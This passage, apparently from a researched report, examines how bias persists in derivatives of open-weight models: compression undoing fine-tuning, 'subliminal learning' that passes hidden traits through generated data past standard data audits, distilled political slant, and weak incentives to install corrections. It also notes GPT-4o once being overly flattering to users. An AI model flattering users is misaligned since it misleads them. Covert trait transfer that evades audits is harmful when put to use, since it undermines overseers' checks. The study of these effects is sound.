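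Copies that stored each weight in four bits changed four to six times as often as copies that used eight. It is therefore surprising that refusals on ten groups of topics returned in an eight-bit copy of R1 1776. Fine-tuning may have changed the weights so slightly that rounding undid much of the change, but Rager and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Researchers don't agree on whether compression makes models more biased on average. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that it increased stereotyping but reduced toxic language, while *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) describes the effects reported so far as mixed. *Fair-GPTQ* (2025) changes the compression method to account for bias, and reports a better balance between fairness and performance than standard methods. Whoever compresses the model, often someone other than the developer,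 has to choose to use this method. R1 1776's page lists 12 compressed versions, and Perplexity's tests of the original provide little information about any of them.

### Traits passed on through generated data

A model trained on another model's output can inherit traits that nobody can see in the text. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a "teacher" model that it loved an animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student often came to prefer the same animal. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), it even brought up owls in answers to everyday questions.

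An auditor who searched the training data for "owl" would find nothing. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) warn in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that standard checks of training data would miss such a signal. Publishing the data doesn't solve this, although it helps if the developer also records which model generated it.

The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that it can also pass between different models if the teacher's answers cover many subjects. So a company that uses one version of an open model to write training data for another might pass on a bias even after deleting every biased sentence.

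*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this happens often. LoRA is a common method of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In the paper's experiments, the effect appeared only with add-ons of certain sizes and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them.

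The effect can still occur in closed models. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through the company's fine-tuning service, though OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them. Most of the evidence concerns harmless preferences for animals, so it is unclear how often social or political biases spread this way.

A bias can also spread through generated text that openly expresses it. The China Media Project tested Bespoke-Stratos-32B, which an American company had trained using DeepSeek-R1. When asked about Taiwan, the model first generated a recommendation of "respect for differing perspectives" and then a statement that the island is part of China. If R1's answers on Taiwan were in the training data, a simple search could have found them.

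### Why derivatives keep the old bias

Like a security repair, a correction to the original model doesn't reach derivatives until their owners add it or repeat their own fine-tuning on the corrected model. Each owner then has to test the result, because further training or compression may have weakened the correction. Karvonen and Marks' edit is even easier to lose, because it is applied while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged. Anyone who copies only the weights gets the uncorrected model.

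Owners often have little reason to go to this trouble. A biased hiring model harms job applicants, who may not know that a model screened them, let alone which one. The employer may never notice the bias unless it runs its own test. Discrimination law gives employers some reason to test, but political slant usually carries no such legal risk.

The China Media Project points out that no common standard requires companies to retrain a model or specifies how, and that the cost discourages them. Nvidia, which was selling access to DeepSeek-R1 at the time, described trustworthy AI in its product information as a "shared responsibility" with the developers who used the model. Those developers could reasonably have expected Nvidia to deal with the slant, in which case it would have gone uncorrected.

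The damage grows when many products depend on the same model. Tse and colleagues warn that a bias in a popular base model can cause many applications to fail in the same way. The same job applicants may then lose out with every employer, as in Kim and colleagues' simulation.

The provider of a closed model can correct it for every customer at once, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o was too flattering, but customers have to accept the provider's idea of fairness.

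A correction that only some owners install is more useful against bias than against jailbreaks, because the few people who refuse a jailbreak fix may be the ones who cause the harm. If 60% of employers install a fairer model, roughly 60% of applicants benefit, assuming the employers are of similar size. Open weights can therefore reduce bias even if many owners never install the correction.

It is hard to measure how many owners adopt a correction. Perplexity's page shows 57,030 downloads of R1 1776 in one month, but a download doesn't show that anyone stopped using the original.
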